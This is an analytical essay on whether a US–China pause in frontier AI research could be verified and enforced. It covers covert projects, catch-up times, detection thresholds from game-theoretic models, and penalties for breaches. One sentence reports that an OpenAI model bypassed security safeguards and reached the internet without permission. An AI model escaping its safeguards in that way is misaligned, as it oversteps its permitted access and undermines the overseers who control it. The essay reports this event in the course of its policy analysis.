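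In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check that research has stopped, and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best for finding covert projects. Both can work without the other government's permission. Scher also guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. That may be right about companies and universities, but it doesn't help predict the effort put into a project whose staff work for the government that enforces the law.

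The only estimate of how likely spies would be to uncover a covert project comes from an online debate with the AI Futures Project, in which a critic of Plan A put the chance at more than 70%. The critic assumed that both governments feared AI enough to dismantle their chip factories. Under a weaker deal, governments might put less effort into spying, and their scientists might have less reason to reveal a secret project.

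### What happens when AI does the research

MIRI's reply assumes that people still do most AI research, and its author says verification would be harder if they did not. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Scher writes that a secret project currently needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI can do the experts' work.

Using AI models in place of researchers would remove much of the risk that somebody talks. Secrecy would also hinder the work less, because a government could let every copy of a model see the whole project, instead of limiting each researcher to one part of it. The government would still need trusted people to run the data centres and judge the results, but probably far fewer than an AI laboratory employs today.

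The AI researchers would need chips to run on, leaving fewer for the experiments they designed. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so this may not limit the project much. A greater worry for the cheating government is that a handful of officials would be supervising a fast-moving project that no outsider could criticise. As in Gan's model, a government that recognised this danger would have less reason to cheat.

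The date of an agreement therefore matters a good deal. If governments had halted AI development before AI could do useful research, every covert project would have had to recruit scarce experts. A deal signed in 2027 would leave both sides with models that can already do some of those experts' work.

### Research that needs very few chips

Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same chips. Inspectors would find it hard to stop people looking for such algorithms. Barnett (2025), also of MIRI, studied how much computing capacity developers had used to develop the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than eight H100s, and about two-thirds took less than 16. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find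 every cluster of that size in the world, with or without inspectors.

A ban on small experiments is thus close to unverifiable in the strict sense. A government could therefore come out of a pause with a stock of ideas it had not tested at large scale, much as Germany kept its submarine designers at work abroad. The value of those ideas is uncertain. Barnett's figures count innovations without weighting them by importance, and Scher cites evidence that several of the most important ones give different benefits at large and small scale. Developers also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. A covert project with a few servers would collect promising ideas without learning which of them work at large scale.

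DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of what efficient algorithms can do with limited hardware. The research group Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was also trained on more powerful chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could repeat the DeepSeek run in 12 days, not counting the experiments before it, but the result would only match a model from late 2024. Epoch AI adds that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

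Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips do more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, ranging from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, 100,000 chips would do the work of 900,000 after two years. A covert project could not count on progress anywhere near that fast, because those rates come from an open industry with millions of chips and thousands of people trying new ideas.

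### Which costs of secrecy would carry over

Some problems that held back secret weapons programmes would affect a secret AI project much less. Code can be copied perfectly, unlike the tacit skills of a biology laboratory. Staff can score a model on standard tests within hours, so faked results would soon be discovered. The project would also start with a large public literature, open models that anyone can download, and everything its staff had learned before the pause.

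A secret project would also have difficulty sharing between compartments the practical experience needed to keep many thousands of chips working together for months. It would have no customers to pay for its electricity or show its developers where the model fails. Buying hardware would be hard too. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that auditing these suppliers would show how many chips exist. But China is building its own chip industry, which nobody would audit under a deal without inspectors. A Chinese project could probably renew its stock, though more slowly and with weaker chips.

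The supply of ideas depends on what the leader does. Choussat and Khoja say secrets constantly leak from AI companies, because employees change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on office chat systems, and because foreign spies can bribe staff or hack the network. They think a country that raced ahead alone would soon find that its rival had the same algorithms, even without the inspectors they propose. An open race therefore helps the follower. A real pause would take that help away, since American companies that had stopped advancing would have nothing new to leak.

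Anthropic says that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has reasons to play down their inventiveness. But if its account is even partly right, a secret project would progress most slowly at the end, because it could follow American work only up to the point where the Americans stopped and would then have to make further advances on its own.

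### Plan A's covert project

Plan A estimates how far a Chinese covert project could get. In one branch of its scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents as the deal begins. The world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development. The secret project takes more than a decade to reach superintelligence, in about 2044.

In the scenario, an unrestricted race would produce superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes full effect. One reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do that one year's work. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it.

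How far the project could get depends heavily on how the speed of research scales with chips. The project has 0.5% of the chips that would otherwise be doing research. As a rough calculation, if speed rose in proportion to chips, the project would take 200 years to make what would otherwise be a year's progress. If speed rose with the square root of the number of chips, it would take 14 years, close to what the scenario shows. With the cube root, it would take six. Nobody knows which is nearest the truth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some support to the view that compute matters a great deal. In their model, growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. But the model rules out by assumption the case that frightens people most, in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips.

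Some critics find Plan A's estimate too alarming, and others find it too reassuring. The plan would make nearly all AI research public, which would help any covert project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the plan's own scenario in which a Chinese company's discovery about AI that learns on the job would be "a huge gift" to secret projects. Another critic, debating with the AI Futures Project, fears that somebody will publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. The AI Futures Project answers that regulators would steer companies towards progress through bigger training runs, which are harder to copy in secret.

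The critic who trusted in espionage thinks the authors worry too much. The critic believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that could not buy more, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last. The critic also doubts that a secret system could do much without factories and robots, which outsiders would see.

The authors' answer to this critic is directly relevant to the kind of pause that Dodge and Hochberg reject. They say a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little under Plan A, because the open projects keep advancing and stay far ahead of it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, likewise write that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. In a complete halt, no open projects advance. The authors imagine a halt that has lasted until 2040, by which time a covert project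 of the same size has made its algorithms ten or even a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The same hidden chips would therefore help a covert project more under a strict pause than under a slowdown that lets everyone advance.

### How quickly could China close the gap?

None of these estimates describes an unverified pause that starts with the United States ahead, so the figures below are only a rough sketch of one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. I assume that Chinese companies working normally would need eight months to reach the point where the Americans stopped, that half of China's 1.1 million chips are used for research, that the average chip matches an H100, and that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips.

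A secret project with 10,000 chips would then need almost five years to catch up. With 100,000, it would need about 19 months. If China kept all 550,000 research chips at work, it would catch up in eight months, the same time it would take if it had never signed. Delays from secrecy would lengthen all three times, and AI that speeds up research would shorten them. Catching up would not yet give China an advantage, and it would have to make any further progress without anyone ahead to follow.

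The fastest version of the project would be the hardest to hide, because most of the Chinese AI industry would have to keep working in secret, and thousands of engineers would know that their government was breaking the agreement. The 10,000-chip version might well go unnoticed for years, but it would still be catching up when a two-year pause ended. A cheating government would probably aim for something in between, and its progress would depend heavily on how much of the research its AI systems could do.

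MIRI mentions that an international authority could replace some of this guesswork with evidence by running its own closely supervised project, with as many chips as it thought a cheating government might have, and seeing how far it got. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, because building dangerous AI to learn whether somebody else could build it might mean chasing "a ghost off of a cliff".

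## Estimating what the side that keeps its word loses

If the United States kept a pause while China secretly carried on, it could lose several things:

- Lead time. Chinese models would get closer to American ones and might overtake them.
- Revenue and investment. Customers pay more for better models, and investors fund data centres partly because they expect better models to come.
- Staff and skills. Researchers might leave for other work, and the teams that run huge training jobs would get out of practice.
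- Knowledge of what is possible. A country that has never built a more capable system may not know what attacks to expect from one. American scientists had a similar problem with Soviet germs after 1969.
- Caution. A government that trusts the treaty may spend less on spying and computer security, or react slowly to signs of a breach.

American companies would lose revenue and staff even if China complied, so an adviser should count those losses against any pause, verified or not. The loss of lead time depends most on cheating, because the gap between the two countries would stay the same if both stopped where they were.

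### How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

Recent estimates mostly put the American lead at six to nine months. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six. The writer Dan Wang gives six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine.

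In Gan's model, if the United States stops with a six-month lead, China takes 12 months to catch up. China advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or absorbing American ideas. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, about 10.6% in Gan's calibration. As the gap shrinks, China has less left to copy and has to rely more on its own research, so its progress slows.

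Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, eight from the leader's ideas and two from its own research. The leader also gains 10 points a month, so its lead is six months. If the leader stops, the follower covers the first 30 points in about four months. Its gains from the leader's ideas shrink in proportion to the gap, so the other 30 points take about eight months. Gan's formula for the total catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap, a is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Here G is 60, a is 2 and δ is 8/60, which gives about 12 months.

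The next table applies the same formula to followers that copy less. The last column extends the example to a two-year pause in which only the leader stops. It gives the follower's new lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Share of follower's progress that came from the leader | Time to catch up | Follower's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 7.8 months |
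| None | 6 months | 18 months |

The honest party's loss therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress now comes from the leader. The table assumes steady speeds, but Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, gives similar catch-up times of 9.1 months if 61% of the follower's initial progress came from the leader and 7.6 months if 41% did.

Gan calculated their own figure of 81% by taking the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. Citing the 81% as evidence for the 12 months is therefore circular. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lead would have implied 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

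tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop. However, analysts told Fortune that training on American models is not the only reason Chinese companies have been catching up, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. They have also learned to do more with less compute.

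Gan's follower also looks too weak to represent China. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, so the Chinese laboratory would have nearly 30% of the American one's compute. If compute were the only difference, the follower would do research at about half the leader's speed, and by Gan's figures it would catch up in roughly seven months.

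Theft could shorten the time much further. Gan assumes that ideas spread gradually, but Parrack points out that a state able to steal a finished model could erase much or all of the lead overnight, and that American companies are not on track to keep such a state out. The honest party would then lose its lead whether or not it had signed an agreement.

However, all these times assume that China keeps its whole industry working. A smaller hidden project would take longer. The previous section's eight-month estimate also left out the fading benefit of copying, so it may be too short. An adviser might reasonably plan for a lead that lasts seven to 12 months against a rival working at full speed, if nobody steals the leading models.

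### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that only slows down can keep its lead much longer. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes if the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same level. Against Gan's weak follower, the leader would need less than 1% of its compute to do this, compared with the 50% it uses for research at full speed. If the Chinese laboratory had the compute Parrack estimates, the American one would need about 14%. In both cases, the gap would shrink for a while, leaving less time to respond to bad news.

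Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China (Wang says seven). Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, and Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute works about 1.9 times as fast. But American companies could match China's research effort with a small part of their compute and use the rest to serve customers or defend networks. If China put half its compute into research and the Americans matched that amount, the Americans would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

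This argument is about slowing research while people continue to use AI. Under a complete halt, the Americans could not use their extra chips to keep up with a China that cheated. They could still run far more copies of existing models, which helps a lot with work like finding and fixing security flaws. The extra copies would help less against a secret Chinese model that was clearly better.

### What restraint has cost Anthropic

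Anthropic has recently tried some restraint without any agreement. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that pretraining of its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of building them, would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's essay: "A six-week delay is very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

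The delay is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, on top of dozens who moved earlier. They come from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They remain at the company and still work on its models, so they should lose little of their skill.

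Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company does the right thing at a cost only some of the time. Anthropic's existing models remain on sale, which limits the loss.

Most of the immediate benefit goes to OpenAI and Google, which can use the six weeks to win customers. A treaty that bound every American company would remove much of Anthropic's disadvantage, and Amodei argues in the September essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, and Anthropic has continued its other research in the meantime.

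Continuing development can also cause delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. An adviser who compares a pause with uninterrupted progress will therefore overstate what the honest party gives up.

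### What a rival could gain legally

Under a cap at the present American level, China could catch up without cheating, and the United States could lose its whole lead within a year. But the United States would know this before signing. In the payoff formulas used earlier, if the American share of control fell from 60% to 50%, the value of a kept deal would fall from 2.86 to 2.5, still above the 1.24 for an open race. The United States might also regain its lead. If both countries resumed development at the same level and American laboratories worked 1.9 times as fast, they would be six months ahead again after about 13 months, so long as few of their ideas leaked.

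Negotiators could freeze each country at its own level, but China would have little reason to agree. They could compromise on a cap somewhat above China's level and below America's, with existing American models exempt. China would gain something by signing, and the United States would keep part of its lead.

China could also build chip factories during a pause. Gan's model doesn't cover this, because it assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries regardless of the treaty. If Chinese compute doubled every six months and American compute only every year, a nine-to-one advantage would fall to about two to one in two years and disappear in a little over three. That assumption is pessimistic, given how much trouble China has had getting advanced chipmaking equipment.

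Much of this growth would also happen without a deal, since export controls already give China a strong reason to build factories. An adviser should count only the difference the deal makes. Washington might relax its controls to get China's signature, or American investors might order fewer chips if companies could not train larger models. Wang attributes the American advantage partly to revenue, which pays for compute and attracts talented engineers, including many from China. A long pause could weaken that advantage by reducing revenue, even if no chips were smuggled.

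Amodei wants export controls to continue alongside talks, and supports three bills in Congress to restrain China, according to Mowshowitz. In Gan's model, however, stopping leaks delays the follower more than slowing chip growth does, at least at first. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

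Even if chip production grew equally fast on both sides, the chips accumulated during the deal could speed up AI development afterward, because companies could turn them all to training at once. In Gan's calibration, it normally takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a two-year pause, the extra compute would cut that to 6.5 months. The 24-month pause would therefore delay AI that surpasses human scientists by only about 12 months.

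The United States would own most of the accumulated chips, so it would not necessarily fall behind. But a rival with as much compute as the United States could cover the American lead in less time. It would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause and 1.2 months after two years. Both countries would also have less time to notice that a new model was dangerous before building the next one.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether to argue for slowing chip production as well. That would keep chips from piling up, but it would make computing more expensive for hospitals, scientists and everyone else who uses the permitted models. Governments could instead let chips pile up and raise the limit on training in steps, but they would have to agree on the steps, and the country with fewer chips would want them to be small.

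### Are democracies more tightly bound?

Dodge and Hochberg think that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, but that nobody would enforce it against Chinese ones. Wang's essay gives this some indirect support by describing the United States as a "lawyerly society" and China as an "engineering state". An American AI company that defied a federal ban would risk lawsuits, and its employees could go to a reporter, whereas a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would risk prison.

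Courts are less useful for uncovering a government's own secrets. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents describing the surveillance. Large parts of the programme had by then been running for years.

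American officials have also disobeyed arms control orders. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The amount was tiny, but the Senate took five years to find out. An American president might be able to run a secret AI project throughout a short pause.

China has leaks too. In February 2024, someone published hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Leaks like this are too unpredictable to rely on, but a Chinese official planning a secret project would have to consider them.

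The asymmetry is therefore strong for companies and much weaker for governments. It could still hurt the United States, because most American frontier research happens in companies. Beijing might also order its laboratories to combine their chips, whereas Amodei notes that even coordinating to slow down raises legal difficulties for American companies. But if one American laboratory had a quarter of the country's AI compute, and the nine-to-one ratio is right, that laboratory would have more than twice as much as all of China.

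Congress can also decide how tightly a treaty binds American companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that a treaty doesn't automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Congress could pass a law that limits American companies only while the president certifies that China appears to be complying. This would reduce the risk that the companies stay restricted after China breaks the deal, but it would give China another reason to doubt that the United States would stay in it.

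### Hedges and what they cost

A fixed end date limits the loss. In the invented example, a six-month pause would leave the United States with between a fifth and a third of its original lead over China, even if China ignored the deal completely and half or more of its progress had come from American ideas. After a two-year pause, the United States would be behind. But six months is not long for safety research, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Governments could agree to a short pause and renew it, though either side could demand something new at each renewal.

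An exit clause helps if the honest party can use it before losing its lead. If the other side needs 12 months to catch up, the three months' notice in the Biological Weapons Convention would use up a quarter of that time, and the two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty would last twice as long as the lead. The honest party could also ask for the right to leave immediately if it found a serious breach. But the other side could leave just as quickly, which makes it riskier for either to give up anything it could not get back.

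Continued safety research would keep skilled people employed and familiar with large models. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so these researchers would have plenty to study without training new ones. But some of their work would also help build stronger models, and a cheat could describe a forbidden experiment as safety research. Publishing the results would help everyone make AI safer but might also help the rival catch up.

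To restart quickly, American companies would need working data centres, up-to-date training software and people who had practised using it. Revenue from the permitted models could pay for many of the data centres. Keeping teams ready to restart would be an extra expense, and Beijing could mistake their exercises for preparations to break the deal. Inviting Chinese observers might reassure Beijing but would show them American methods.

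A supervised project like the one MIRI mentions, built to find out how far a cheat could get, could replace some of the lost knowledge. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 of them would cost about $1.75 billion a year. A leak might do more harm than that expense, because the project would again give a secret Chinese programme a leader to copy.

A safer version of this test would give the team a model from two years earlier and a limited number of chips, and ask them to reach the present frontier. The team would create nothing new, so a leak would do little harm. But unless the government found researchers who didn't already know which ideas had worked, the test would overestimate how fast a secret project could progress.

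## How much detection, and how early, is enough to deter cheating

A government considering cheating must weigh the possible gain against the chance that the other side finds out in time, so an agreement can deter cheating even if many cheats would escape detection. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that negotiators should instead make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the rational choice. Gan's model of an AI pause quantifies "enough".

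### The detection threshold

In Gan's model, proof of a secret advance turns up at random, an average of m times a month. The chance that none turns up during a response window of w months is e^(−mw), so the honest party catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

A cheat that escapes gets T, the payoff for an unanswered breakout, which is 3.2 in the baseline. If the honest party catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own development, and the cheat gets only R, the 1.0 from an open race. By complying, the same country would have got C, or 2.5. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

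e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

The chance of escape can therefore be no higher than (C − R)/(T − R), which is 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking natural logarithms turns this into a minimum rate of findings:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is, and its baseline value is 0.383. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time China would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The minimum rate is then 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average, but there is a 32% chance of one within the 12-month window.

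An adviser can apply the formula without logarithms by asking whether, if China ran a secret frontier project for a year, the United States would have at least a one-in-three chance of proving it before the year was over. Proof from an inspector, a satellite or a defector counts equally in the formula, so a deal without inspectors could pass the test.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that detection could also fail. American agencies had well-founded suspicions 60 months after the treaty took effect, and the first defector with solid evidence arrived after about 175 months. If those were the average waiting times, the chance of detection in any 12 months would have been 18% for well-founded suspicion and 7% for solid evidence. Both figures are well below 32%, though one case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and an AI project would leave different traces.

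### Why a one-in-three chance may not be enough

At the 32% detection threshold, a country that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. That threshold only makes a government with exactly these payoffs indifferent between cheating and complying. If an American adviser thinks there is a 25% chance that Chinese leaders would cheat regardless, because they are reckless or value the prize more than in the model, the chance of a successful breakout is 17% (25% × 68%).

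Deterrence depends more on the rival's estimate of the chance of detection than on the true figure. Intelligence agencies keep their methods secret, so Chinese leaders might believe they had a 90% chance of escaping detection when the true chance was 60%. If they cheated as a result and the United States caught them, it would probably be too late to prevent the attempt, and perhaps too late to respond. Showing Beijing some of what American agencies can see would help to deter cheating, but it would also teach Beijing what to hide.

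The threshold rises if the rival has less to gain from the deal. If China got a 40% share of control instead of half, deterring it would take a 43% chance of timely detection. Even ample monitoring does not guarantee restraint. In Gan's model a race always remains possible, because both governments will cheat if each expects the other to.

A country that could not survive a single successful breakout should base its detection rate on the risk it can tolerate. To keep the chance of escape no higher than β, it needs a rate of at least ln(1/β)/w. One possible standard comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), models of its inspections use a target of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. Meeting that target over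 a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that deters cheating in Gan's baseline.

### What both sides will pay, and the clock

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because neither government will spend more on it than the deal is worth. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than an open race to each country, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so each country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. This is well above the 0.032 needed for deterrence at the start of the pause, but far below the 0.19 needed for a 90% chance of detection. Both sides would accept that higher rate only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

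The time left to respond to a breach then shrinks, even if both countries comply and the gap between their best models stays the same. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and makes the same progress in less time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
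|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each government, so by month 24 each would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. After that, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating is still technically possible but costs more than the pause is worth.

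A treaty that kept the same detection standard throughout could become useless without anyone noticing. Inspectors who promised to find any breach within a year could take ten months and still meet the standard, but a cheater that started a year into the pause would have caught up after 8.6 months.

The next table gives the last month in which the deal holds, which depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how quickly the honest party can restart.

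| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

For a 36-month pause, the calculation stops at month 31.8, because anyone who starts cheating after that could not catch up before the pause ends. At the baseline cost, each month it takes to restart shortens the deal by about four months, which is a strong argument for keeping data centres and teams ready.

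A stronger follower shortens the deal much more. If China relied on American ideas for 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, the deal would last only until month 2.5. Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implies a catch-up time of about seven months, barely longer than the 6.9 months the deal needs. An adviser who accepts that estimate should not rely on the deal lasting until month 18.9, or on any deal with monitoring as expensive as Gan assumes.

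The United States could cheat too, so China also needs enough time to respond. In Gan's main example, China always has 12 months to respond to an American breach. If that window shrinks as American compute grows, the deal ends at month 12.4, because China can no longer rely on catching a breach in time.

Governments can make a deal last longer. If both do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and can verify that they do, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's game, this extends the deal to month 25.5. Governments could also limit chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical study of how inspectors could check compliance, reaches a similar conclusion without game theory. It predicts that violations will get easier as chips multiply and algorithms improve, and describes limits on AI hardware as a costly way to keep verification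 workable for longer.

The upper limit matters less for a deal without inspectors because it applies to monitoring that both governments must agree to pay for. Each government already pays for its own spies and satellites, and would probably keep doing so without a deal. The harder question for a deal without inspectors is whether spies and satellites produce proof often enough as the window shrinks.

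### How a slower secret project helps

Anything that slows a cheating party gives the honest party more time to catch it. If secrecy extended the detection window from 12 months to 18, the rate needed for deterrence would fall from 0.032 to 0.021 findings a month (0.383/18). If the rate stayed at 0.032, the chance of catching the cheating in time would rise from 32% to 44%.

A smaller project takes longer to catch up, so less frequent detection is enough to deter it. By the earlier rough estimate, a covert project with 10,000 chips would need almost five years to catch up. One finding every 13 years on average would deter it, which is not much better than the West's record with the Soviet programme. A project with 100,000 chips would need about 19 months, and deterring it would require a finding about every four years.

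But small projects are also harder to find, so a cheating government would choose the size that gave it the best chance of finishing undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a monitoring system is only about as good as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will take the route least likely to be detected. In a deal without inspectors, that probably means cheating inside a known data centre.

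Monitoring can also make a breakout less valuable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American government report, treats this effect as separate from the chance of detection. A cheater that expects surprise inspections may have to use fewer chips or divide them among several sites. If such precautions reduced the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, a 17% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

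The window would also shrink more slowly if a project were confined to a secret stock of chips that it could not easily replace. Gan's cheat benefits from all the growth in its country's compute, whereas this project would speed up only through better algorithms. Without inspectors, though, the government could also use its known data centres, and their compute would keep growing.

### After detection, what?

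All these figures assume that the honest party responds. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned this assumption during negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will deter a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

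Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that the injured country would keep up economic sanctions once it had other business with the violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains that Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses. Restorative measures return both sides to the position they would have been in without the agreement. Punitive measures, such as a large arms build-up, leave the violator worse off than that. Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent because the violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

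In Gan's model, the only response to cheating is to restart the race, so a rival caught cheating ends up in the race it would have had anyway. This can still deter cheating, because the rival loses a pause it valued at 2.5. If it valued the pause at only 1.2, slightly more than the race, deterring it would take a 91% chance of timely detection. The threat to restart is therefore useful against a government that wants the deal to last, but almost useless against one that signed only to slow the other side down.

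The threat must also be credible. Once the honest party has caught the cheat, it can restart and get R, or keep waiting and get S, so it will restart only if R is larger. In Gan's formulas, that means

(1 − p₂) × ½Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Restarting development is worthwhile for a country if the share of strategic control it would win back, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the country values. In the baseline, which assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, the first quantity is 1.2 and the second is 0.8, so restarting is worthwhile. It would not be if that risk were above 53%.

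The people most afraid of AI therefore have the most trouble making the threat to restart the race credible. In the scenario where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The deal then holds until month 10.4. If the risk is only 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the deal lasts about three days at the baseline cost of monitoring.

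Even a credible plan can fail if nobody agrees on the evidence. Britain and France knew about many of Germany's breaches of Versailles and still did little. Roberts adds that allies came to doubt American evidence, partly because Washington never convinced critics that a Sudanese medicine factory it bombed in 1998 had made weapons. Some allies may also have preferred arguing about the evidence to acting on it. Allies could easily doubt American evidence again, because proof of a secret training run might come from a spy whom Washington could not expose.

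*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study from Dodge's institute, NIPP, examines Iklé's question through four cases, including a more successful one. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The United States later refused to sign a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone, and in 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle it. The United States got its way by withholding something the Soviets wanted, without a new arms race. The process took six years, which was acceptable for an unfinished radar but would be far too long for an AI project.

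### MIRI's harsher penalties

MIRI's draft treaty calls for a faster response and harsher penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, inspectors must get into the suspected site within 24 hours. The council can demand that a violator give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

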